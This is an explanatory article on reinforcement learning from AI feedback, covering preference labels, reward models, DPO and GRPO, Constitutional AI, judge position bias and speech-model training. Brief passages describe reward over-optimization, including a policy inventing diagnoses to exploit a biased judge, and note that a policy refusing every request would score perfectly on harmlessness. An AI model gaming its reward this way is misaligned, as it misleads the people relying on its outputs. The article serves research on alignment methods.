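# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback beyond text: training speech, image and video systems, and the inputs they receive, on a model's preference labels

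## What a preference label is and how it trains a model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains one AI model on the judgements of another. The model in training, called the policy, produces two outputs for the same request, and a second model, called the judge, picks the better one. That choice is a preference label. Training on thousands of these labels shifts the policy towards the kind of output the judge picks. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the picking. RLAIF is appealing mainly because human labels cost money and take time, especially when someone has to listen to a recording or watch a clip before choosing. Researchers established RLAIF on text and have since applied it to systems that speak, describe pictures, draw or move, and to the inputs those systems receive. It is less clear that a model's labels deserve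 as much trust in these settings as they do on text.

The arithmetic is the same whether a person or a model supplies the preference label. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses one set of formulas for both RLHF and RLAIF.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two summaries of a Reddit post, whose writer adopted two kittens, found that they had a parasite, and wants the adoption fee back. Summary A, in three sentences, mentions that the agency had disclaimed any vet bills, says that a diagnosis of Giardia came two days later, and asks how to reclaim the fee. Summary B, in two short sentences, says that the kittens have a parasite and asks whether the writer can get the money back. The judge picked A, calling it coherent and accurate, but Lee and colleagues classify the Giardia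 detail as a hallucination, meaning that the model that wrote the summary made it up.

A label can be a single choice ("A") or a soft label, which gives each output a probability (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B). To get soft labels, Lee and colleagues end the judge's instructions just before the answer and record the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next word. They do this twice, with the summaries in opposite orders, and average the results to offset position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. If A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label for A is 0.6.

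### From labels to a score

A label is a comparison, whereas training needs a quantity to push up. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

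Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 that A is preferred. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives about 0.73, a gap of 2 about 0.88, and a gap of 1 against A about 0.27. Adding ten points to both summaries' scores leaves the probability unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in score, not their absolute level. The model also assumes that all the labels reflect a single scale, although the people or models who supply them may value different things.

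The next step is to fit a model that predicts these scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, took a language model that could already summarize, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on human choices between summaries. The result is a reward model. For each labelled pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

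Suppose the label marks A as the better summary. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two summaries equally, 0.31 if it scores A higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores B higher by 1. So the pairs that the reward model ranks the wrong way have the highest loss and change its parameters most.

With a plain label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so training on a single pair keeps pushing the scores apart. Lee and colleagues use a cross-entropy loss in which a soft label of 0.6 weights the two possible outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4. This loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.4 and rises beyond that. A soft label near 0.5 therefore produces a modest difference in score, provided that it reflects real uncertainty.

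### From the score to the policy

The reward model now stands in for the judge. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become likelier. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model learned from a limited collection of summaries, and its scores may mean little for text unlike them. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually a product of supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce example outputs):

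maximize the average of r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is an output, π(y) is the probability that the policy produces it, π₀(y) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose summary A scores 2.0 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.3 and lowers the score to 1.7, while a β of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.5 and lowers it to 0.5. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and most papers call the penalty term the KL penalty.

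Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. Keeping them close guards against over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about stalls or falls. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves. If the labels favour the wrong outputs, the policy still shifts toward them, and a larger β only makes the shift smaller.

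### DPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for much of the work outside text, and both simplify this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the same equation gives the score in terms of the policy. It is β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every output to a given request. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so the constant cancels. With A as the preferred summary, what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

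DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose after some updates the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B. The bracket is then log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.386. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 0.139, the sigmoid of that is 0.535, and the loss is 0.626. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update pushes the probability of A up and that of B down, more strongly when the policy's implied scores rank the pair wrongly. But the loss depends only on the first ratio divided by the second. A policy that writes A 0.8 times as often as before and B 0.2 times as often has the same loss, although it has become less likely to write either.

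Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it for mathematical problems, samples a group of outputs for one request, scores each, and computes for each an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four summaries of the kitten post score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22 (dividing by the group size of four; some implementations divide by three). The advantages are then 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first summary more likely and the last two less likely, while the second's advantage of zero has no direct effect. Every word of a summary receives that summary's advantage. The group mean replaces the additional model that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses to estimate the expected score. GRPO also keeps a KL penalty, but puts it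 directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the score.

Dividing by the spread of the scores can be a problem when a model does the scoring. Scores of 6.1, 6.0, 5.95 and 5.95 give the same four advantages as before, although the differences are a twentieth of the size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the lower the spread within a group, the larger the advantages. If those small differences are noise in the judge, they affect the policy as much as the larger differences did. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does, but its purpose is to prevent division by zero when the scores are nearly identical.

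*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, classifies DPO as offline, meaning that the pairs exist before training starts, and GRPO as online, meaning that the current policy generates new outputs during training. This distinction reflects common practice more than the mathematics. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that DPO can also run online if a judge is available to label new pairs.

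### Labels and scores

A preference label records which of two outputs a judge prefers, while a score rates a single output with a number. Basic DPO requires labels and GRPO requires scores, but judges often produce whichever is more convenient, and developers convert it to the form they need.

Scores are easy to turn into preference labels. *Align-SLM* (Lin, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that continues a spoken passage. A judge rates each continuation from 1 to 5. Continuations at or above one threshold become preferred examples, those at or below a lower threshold become rejected examples, and the rest are discarded. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that describes pictures. It splits each description into single claims and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the clock in the picture reads 11:20. The judge answers each question,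 and the description with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one in the pair.

A reward model turns a collection of labels into scores, but training can also skip the labels. In a variant that Lee and colleagues describe, the judge rates a summary from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each and then rescaled. If the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average before rescaling is 7.5.

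A preference label doesn't record how much better the winner is, so a pair rated 5 and 4 gets the same label as a pair rated 5 and 1. It also marks a winner even when both summaries are bad. Scores depend on a judge that uses the scale consistently. They are also of little use for training if the judge gives nearly everything a 7, though that judge may still order two summaries correctly when it compares them side by side. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes generosity that applies to the whole group but not a bias in favour of some of its members.

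### What training changes, and what the judge receives

The policy in these formulas does not have to be the system whose output the judge compares. Training can change the model that produces the output, as in the summary example, or it can leave that model frozen, with its parameters fixed, and change the written prompt that goes into it. In *POET* (2025), the policy is a prompt writer, a language model that rewrites a user's request before an image generator receives it. The judge compares two images, but the A and B in the DPO loss are the two prompts that led to them. A developer can train the prompt writer this way without access to the generator's internals.

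The third place is the encoder, which turns an image or a sound into vectors that a language model can take as input. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) presents a system of this kind, ESPER. Its encoder turns a picture into ten vectors, and GPT-2, a frozen language model, writes a caption from them. CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space, then scores how similar the caption is to the picture. The learning signal has to pass back through GPT-2 to reach the encoder, so training the encoder requires access to GPT-2's internals.

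The other distinction is between text-only and multimodal judges. A multimodal judge receives the sound, image or video itself. A text-only judge reads only words, so speech or images must first be converted into text, and anything lost in the conversion, such as the tone of voice in a spoken sentence, cannot affect the label.

| What training changes | The judge receives a text version | The judge receives the sound, image or video |
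|---|---|---|
| The model that produces the output | Lin and colleagues: a speech model, with a judge that reads transcripts | Yu and colleagues' RLAIF-V: a model that describes pictures, with a judge that receives the picture |
| The written prompt for a frozen model | – | *POET*: a prompt writer, with labels from comparisons of the finished images |
| The vectors an encoder gives to a frozen model | – | Yu and colleagues' ESPER: an encoder for GPT-2, with CLIP comparing caption and picture |

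RLAIF-V fits its cell a little awkwardly because the policy's output is already text, but it belongs there because the judge also receives the image that the text describes. Not every judge that reads text belongs in the middle column. *VPO* (2025) trains a model to rewrite prompts for video generation, and some of its labels come from a language model that checks the rewritten prompt against the user's request. That judge reads the prompt itself rather than a written description of the video. A second set of labels comes from the videos. The two empty cells are possible in principle, since a text-only judge could work from a written description of the image.

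### Where views part

Most disagreement about RLAIF concerns the labels. Liu and colleagues treat the judge model's choice as a proxy for a person's, so the obvious measure is agreement, the share of pairs on which a person would have picked the same output. This rate is harder to interpret than to compute, because people also disagree with one another, and a judge can match them on the easy pairs but fail on the close ones.

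A judge can also match them without having checked anything. When Lee and colleagues sampled the judge's reasoning on the kitten post with more randomness, it picked B and credited B with the Giardia diagnosis, which appears only in A, even though all the text was in its input. When the evidence is a picture or a recording, a judge may favour the more fluent or more detailed description whether or not the evidence supports it. People who use a multimodal judge assume that the picture affects the label.

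The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or consistent. If a judge flips one label in five at random, a true score gap of 1 looks like a gap of about 0.57, so A still scores higher than B, although the signal is weaker. But if the judge consistently favours summaries that name a specific diagnosis, the policy can raise its score by inventing diagnoses, and more training will produce more of them. A reward model's accuracy on the original pairs gives limited assurance against this because, as Liu and colleagues explain, optimization can concentrate on outputs that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent when the judge supplied its labels.

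## The case from text: AI labels can replace human ones

The best evidence for AI labels comes from an experiment on text. Lee and colleagues took pairs of outputs that people had already labelled, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human raters who compared the two policies had no clear preference. If that result holds generally, a developer can replace paid labellers with a model and lose nothing that users would notice. The idea predates this experiment, and its first advocates had aims beyond saving money.

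### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term RLAIF and gave several reasons for letting a model do the labelling. RLHF usually takes tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read and summarise even when a developer publishes them. A short list of written principles can state the goal of training in a form that anyone can inspect. Developers can then change the goal by editing a principle instead of paying people to label again. Bai and colleagues also expected AI systems to match or exceed people at more and more tasks, which would make it impossible for people to supervise everything those systems do. They wanted to learn early how far AI could help with supervision.

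"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes an attempt to train a helpful and harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. The method started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, criticized its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten answers produced a safer starting model for reinforcement learning.

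The next stage used AI labels. The starting model wrote two responses to each harmful request. A separate judge received the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities that the judge assigned to "A" and "B" became a soft label.

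This produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both sets. In this first RLAIF system, AI labels therefore replaced human ones only for harmlessness.

Soft labels worked much better than plain choices. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning before answering, it usually settled on one response, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.97 became 0.6, which in the Bradley–Terry model cuts the target gap between the two scores from about 3.5 to 0.4. Without this limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

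Crowdworkers found the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both goals. This is encouraging, but the assistants differed in more than the source of their labels. The RLAIF assistant began reinforcement learning from the model trained on rewritten answers, while the RLHF assistant began from a plain pretrained model. The RLHF assistant was also tested on a different standard from the one it had learned. Bai and colleagues suspect that the older human labels rewarded evasive answers, whereas they told the crowdworkers in the final comparison to prefer answers that explained their objections. This mismatch weakens the comparison, but it also illustrates the argument about editing principles, because the human labels were out of date and fixing them would have required collecting new ones.

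### How Lee and colleagues obtain a label

Lee and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of the labels' source. They used three existing collections of human preferences, one each for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue replies, and harmless dialogue replies. Their judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest of three sizes of a Google language model used in the study. It had learned to follow instructions but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning.

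The labelling prompt has four parts. The first is a preamble describing the task. The short version asks which summary is better, and the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, as a guide for human raters would. The second part, which is optional, gives worked examples. The third contains the Reddit post and its two summaries. The last is an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the next word the judge produces is its answer.

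The judge assigns a probability to every possible next word. Lee and colleagues keep only the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. In the kitten example, the 0.7 for summary A could come from 0.56 for "1" and 0.24 for "2", with the other 0.20 spread over other words. The soft label is the average of this rescaled probability and the one summary A gets when the summaries are shown in the opposite order.

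The judge can also reason before it answers. Lee and colleagues first replace the prompt's ending with a request to consider the two summaries and explain which is better. They then add the explanation to the original prompt so that the answer depends on it, restore the ending "Preferred Summary=", and read the probabilities as before.

They used a different prompt for each task. The summary prompt had the detailed preamble and reasoning, and the helpfulness prompt had the short preamble and reasoning. The harmlessness prompt had the short preamble, two examples and no reasoning, and asked which response was more harmful. They chose the prompts whose labels were closest to human ones on a few thousand pairs per task. Setting up the AI judge therefore still used human labels, though far fewer than a reward model needs.

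### Position bias and the two-order remedy

To measure position bias, Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often it chose the same position both times. The largest model, PaLM 2 L, did so for 18% of pairs, compared with 21% for PaLM 2 S and 56% for PaLM 2 XS, the smallest. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first summary, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second.

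Averaging over both orders turns most of the position bias into uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to whichever summary comes second. Summary A gets 0.1 in one order and 0.9 in the other, so its label is 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the two summaries equally. If the judge also slightly prefers A, the figures might be 0.2 and 0.9, and the label of 0.55 preserves that preference. A strong position bias therefore makes the labels weak but not necessarily wrong. Averaging does not correct a bias towards features of the text, such as length, because a judge that favours longer summaries will favour them in either position.

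Position bias remains common in small judge models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often a judge's verdict did not reverse too. The rate was 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In its own evaluations, the paper therefore queries the judge twice on every pair, once in each order, as Lee and colleagues did.

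Stronger models are generally less biased by the order in which they see two answers, but not always. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the win rate for one position is from 50% when a judge sees every pair in both orders. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers predicted that three newer reasoning models would all stay below 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did not.

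This measure can understate a judge's bias, because a tendency to pick the first answer on some pairs cancels a tendency to pick the second on others. Counting individual reversals avoids this problem and tends to give worse results. *LLMAdBench* (2026) counted them for eight judges comparing answers that contained advertising. Even the best judge gave inconsistent verdicts 24% of the time, and the average was 31%.

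Recent models from leading laboratories can still favor an answer because of its position. In tests on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no overall preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in one. Showing the model each pair in both orders is still the safe default, although it doubles the cost of a label.

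### What the two sets of labels trained

In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels for the same pairs. The reward models and policies were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, and they trained each policy with the same reinforcement learning method, which included a KL penalty. The baseline was PaLM 2 XS after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries for the summary task, and a version trained to follow instructions for dialogue.

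Human raters ranked the policies' outputs for about 2,000 requests, with three raters per request. The table shows how often they preferred the first policy in each row to the second. Two columns give estimates for outputs of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
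| RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. Raters also preferred both methods' summaries to the ones Reddit users wrote, choosing RLAIF's 79% of the time and RLHF's 80%.

The adjustment for length matters because people tend to like longer summaries. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The adjustment lowers RLAIF's win rate against the baseline from 71% to 59%, which cuts its lead over an even split from 21 points to 9. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the summaries less than the raw figures suggest, but the improvement was about the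 same with either kind of label.

Training on AI labels produced a more harmless policy than training on human labels. Raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless on its own, because many pairs were equally safe and hard to rank. They judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's replies harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline, and this time the lead over RLHF was significant. Adjusting for length widened that lead slightly. The harmless rate does not measure usefulness, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

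Lee and colleagues also read summaries from both policies. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, in one case stating that the writer was 20 years old. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. When raters scored 70 examples without knowing which policy had written them, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

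Reward models trained on AI labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting which output a person would choose. They were right on about 74% of held-out summary pairs, against 79% for the models trained on human labels, and they also trailed on both dialogue tasks. Yet raters judged the policies trained with them to be as good or better. A defender of RLAIF can reasonably argue that the finished policy is what matters, and that a judge can train a good one without reproducing every human choice.

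That conclusion has limits. The experiment compared a model only with the people who had labelled these particular collections, and Lee and colleagues regard trained experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment. They also tried a fourth collection, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but neither RLHF nor RLAIF gave a meaningful improvement on it after they corrected for length. In addition, an off-the-shelf language model helped choose which saved version of each policy went to the human raters, who made the final judgement.

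### A judge no larger than the policy

PaLM 2 L is much larger than the policy it helped to train, so RLAIF might merely pass on the abilities of a stronger model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 L was the judge, and the difference was not significant. Both figures were 59% after adjustment for length.

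This result is surprisingly good, given that the judge chose the same position in both orders for more than half of the pairs. Averaging its preferences over the two orders may explain this. When the judge chose by position, the averaged label would have been close to 0.5 and had little effect on the reward model, so most of the influence would have come from pairs where the judge chose based on the text.

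Lee and colleagues then removed the reward model, in a variant they call direct RLAIF. A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy's outputs away from those the reward model was trained on. A developer can periodically collect new labels and train a new reward model, but that takes time. In direct RLAIF, the judge rates each new output during training.

The judge rates summaries from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). Lee and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescale this average, s, to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward is (s − 5.5) / 4.5, so an average of 7.5 becomes a reward of about 0.44, and an average of 3 becomes about −0.56. The average distinguishes summaries that would get the same single rating, since a summary rated 7 with near certainty gets a lower reward than one for which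 the judge splits its probability between 7 and 8.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge, raters preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the same judge and a reward model. When raters saw the two policies' summaries side by side, they chose direct RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment for length. On helpfulness, they preferred direct RLAIF to the baseline 66% of the time. The judge for helpfulness was exactly the same model as the starting policy, so the model's ratings of its own outputs were enough to train a version that people preferred.

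Lee and colleagues suggest that the gain arises because the scores stay current as the policy changes and because no information is lost in training a second model to imitate the judge. However, the judge has to run on every output sampled during training, whereas a set of labels only has to be produced once. They used the small judge here to limit this computation, and they did not try the method on harmlessness.

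Scoring outputs one at a time also means their order can't affect the result, but some position bias can remain. When a prompt spells out each level of a five-point scale, some judges favour a level because of its place in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the favoured place varied by judge. Rotating the list always spread the bias evenly. It brought the scores measurably closer to human ones in 8 of 12 tests, mainly with the most biased judges, and made no clear difference in the other four.

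### The saving, and whether mixing labels helps

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, more than ten times as much. For the AI label, they use the 2023 price of GPT-4 and assume that the judge sees each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, reading 830 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writing 61 each time. For the human label, they apply Google Cloud's rate at the time, about $0.11 for every 50 words, to the 304 words of an average post and its two summaries. They leave out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts, and setting up the judge.

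The price gap has since widened. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a textbook chapter with figures for 2026, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent. That makes AI labels at least 100 times cheaper. Lambert credits their low price with opening preference training to people who could never have paid for human labels.

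Lee and colleagues tested whether training a summarization reward model on human and AI labels together would beat using either alone, as it ought to if the two kinds of label had different strengths. They found no benefit from adding AI labels. Raters preferred the policy trained with mixed labels to the baseline 71% of the time, against 74% for human labels alone in the same test, and the difference was not significant.

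That test covers only the simplest way of combining AI and human labels. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's outputs, or using far more AI labels than human ones. Lambert describes later research in which people label a set of challenging examples and a model labels the rest. This makes more economic sense than paying for both kinds of label on the same pair.

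### AI feedback in text training in 2025–26

The experiments with PaLM 2 date from 2023 and 2024, and AI feedback has since become routine. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in the research literature and recommends trying AI labels first. Developers of large systems still pay for human labels.

Anthropic uses preferences from both people and models for Claude. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". These rankings can help to train later versions of Claude, as AI labels did for the first constitutional assistant in 2022. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that it still engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. These statements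 don't give the proportions of human and AI preferences.

Preference labels are also only part of how a model now learns its values. In a 2026 account of its alignment research, Anthropic described training Claude on synthetic documents in line with the constitution, on example responses to difficult questions, and in varied reinforcement learning environments. The first two methods train the model directly on text and don't require comparing pairs of responses.

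Other developers also combine human and AI feedback. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's language models use human preferences from the data company Scale AI as well as feedback from language models. Lambert also reports that frontier laboratories regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though academic studies find AI labels comparable. Both views can be right, because most academic comparisons measure a model's performance on chat tasks, while a company may want finer control over how a product behaves. Lambert knows of no study that has determined the best balance between human and AI labels across a wide range of tasks.

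Lambert also raises a concern that Lee and colleagues' averages could not settle. Human labels tend to be noisy, because people disagree and make mistakes, but they have relatively little consistent bias. AI labels are more uniform and easier to work with at first, but they are also more biased, and a bias they share can show up throughout the trained model.

Much recent work gives the AI judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for one request. The judge checks an answer against the rubric, and the result becomes the reward. This resembles direct RLAIF, except that the judge has explicit criteria for each request. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer criteria such as clear writing and a sense of intrigue.

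In *Rubricon* (2026), a model takes over even the writing of the rubrics. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, uses them to score answers while a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trains on 1,204 health questions. The test uses 500 other questions with rubrics written by experts. The same Gemini model applies these rubrics too, so the test checks whether the machine-written criteria are sound but does little to catch Gemini's errors in applying rubrics.

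Models can also train the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each answer criterion by criterion, and a smaller judge learns to reproduce the median score. Using the median limits the effect of one model's mistake, but it cannot remove an error that most of the models share.

Human preferences remain useful for deciding what the rubrics should reward. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports. The model earns a reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred. It also earns rewards for correct formatting and for a judge's rating of the rubric, but only the reward from human comparisons depends on what readers of the reports wanted.

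People can give an AI judge more to learn from than preference labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a judge on 60,000 labelled pairs, 12,000 of which come with critiques that people wrote in their own words. A critique can explain that the better-written answer lost because it got a fact wrong, which a preference label alone cannot convey. If such a judge is then used to train a policy, the critiques shape that policy through the judge's labels, even though the people who wrote them never see it.

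## The case from speech: labels from a judge that reads transcripts

Speech is a harder test of the results from text, because a text-only judge cannot process the audio it has to label. Lin and colleagues trained a policy that takes in speech and produces speech, with no text in between. Their judge, Mistral 7B, is a text-only model, so it labeled transcripts. Training on those labels still made the policy's speech more coherent, on standard tests and to human listeners.

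The policy was TWIST, a model that continues a recording much as a text model continues a sentence. An encoder turns the recording into 25 vectors per second, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the number of the nearest of 500 sound types. TWIST learns to predict the next number, or speech token. It starts training with a text model's parameters, but its inputs and outputs are all speech tokens. Its continuations often go off topic or repeat themselves. One ended with the words "possible only, easy, only, and".

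### From a recording to a preference label

Each label starts with a prompt, about three seconds of an audiobook. TWIST samples five continuations as speech tokens, and a vocoder turns each one into sound. Whisper, a speech recognizer, transcribes the recordings. Mistral then reads the text of the prompt and of one continuation, and rates the continuation from 1 (very unlikely and irrelevant) to 5 (very likely and highly relevant). It is instructed not to be too strict.

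Mistral gave more than half of TWIST's continuations a score of 2, so Lin and colleagues set the threshold at 3 for preferred examples and 1 for rejected ones. For the prompt "a man was looking in from the corridor behind", a continuation in which the door opens scored 3, and one about a talking dog scored 1. Many prompts yielded no usable pair, so 247,000 recordings produced about 40,000 pairs for the 1.3-billion-parameter version of TWIST and 63,000 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

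DPO then trains TWIST on the speech tokens of each pair and a label showing which recording was preferred. Because TWIST doesn't need Mistral's rating or Whisper's transcript, a text-only judge can provide the training signal for a speech-only model.

Lin and colleagues did all the scoring before training began. An online method would have to run the vocoder, Whisper and Mistral on several new continuations at every step, which they considered computationally infeasible. The drawback is that the labels describe the policy as it was before training. A second round partly made up for this by using new continuations from the improved model, with the thresholds raised to 4 for preferred examples and 2 for rejected ones.

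### What the controls rule out

TWIST might have improved only because it was trained on more audiobooks. To check this, Lin and colleagues continued training one copy of the 1.3B model on the same recordings, using next-token prediction and no labels.

They trained another copy on labels based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely next tokens. In each set of continuations, they labeled the one with the most predictable transcript as preferred and the one with the least predictable transcript as rejected.

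The main test was Topic-StoryCloze, in which the model hears a short story and must identify which of two endings is coherent. Random guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o also rated transcripts of new continuations from 1 to 5, and an automatic predictor called MOSnet estimated, on a similar scale, how good the recordings would sound to a listener.

| Training of the 1.3B model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mistral's rating | Topic-StoryCloze | GPT-4o's rating | Estimated sound quality |
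|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 114.9 | 1.66 | 69.7% | 1.82 | 3.99 |
| Further next-token training | 116.3 | 1.70 | 70.7% | 1.83 | 4.08 |
| DPO, labels from perplexity | 52.1 | 1.88 | 67.7% | 1.85 | 4.00 |
| DPO, labels from Mistral's rating | 100.5 | 2.17 | 74.2% | 2.06 | 3.98 |

Further next-token training barely helped, so extra exposure to audiobooks doesn't explain the gain. Training on the perplexity labels cut perplexity by more than half, as intended, but made the model worse at recognizing a coherent ending. The model improved most on a test of grammar, and Lin and colleagues suspect that perplexity rewards grammatical sentences more than relevant ones. Both kinds of label came from Mistral, so the difference lies in how they used it. Asking it whether a continuation made sense worked better than measuring how much probability it assigned to the words.

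Both kinds of label needed a hand-written filter for repetition in addition to the judge. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so babble can have extremely low perplexity. The filter measures the share of two-word sequences in a transcript that occur more than once. In "the man said the man said the man", every sequence does, so the share is 1. Lin and colleagues set the limit at 0.1 because most of the original audiobook continuations fell below it, while many of TWIST's did not. Under the perplexity method, a continuation above the limit could not be the preferred example. Under the rating method, it counted as a rejected example regardless of Mistral's rating.

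The larger model, with 7B parameters, gained more. With two rounds of training and about three times as much source audio, it rose from 75.4% to 86.8% on Topic-StoryCloze, close to the 90.2% that people score. But the wrong endings in that test are taken at random from other stories, so a model can often pick the right ending just by checking which one is on topic. On Spoken StoryCloze, a harder version whose wrong endings are chosen to be tempting, the same model rose from 55.1% to 61.1%, against 79.2% for people. The model seems to have learned much more about relevance than about common sense from Mistral's labels.

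### What listeners heard

Lin and colleagues also asked people to rate how meaningful the 7B models' continuations of 100 prompts were, with ten people scoring each from 1 to 5. The original TWIST averaged 3.48, and a version trained for two rounds on the smaller set of recordings averaged 3.73. The audiobook's real continuation, passed through the same tokens and vocoder, averaged 3.50. A real sentence from a novel may depend on earlier passages that the listener has not heard, whereas the trained model had learned to stay close to the prompt.

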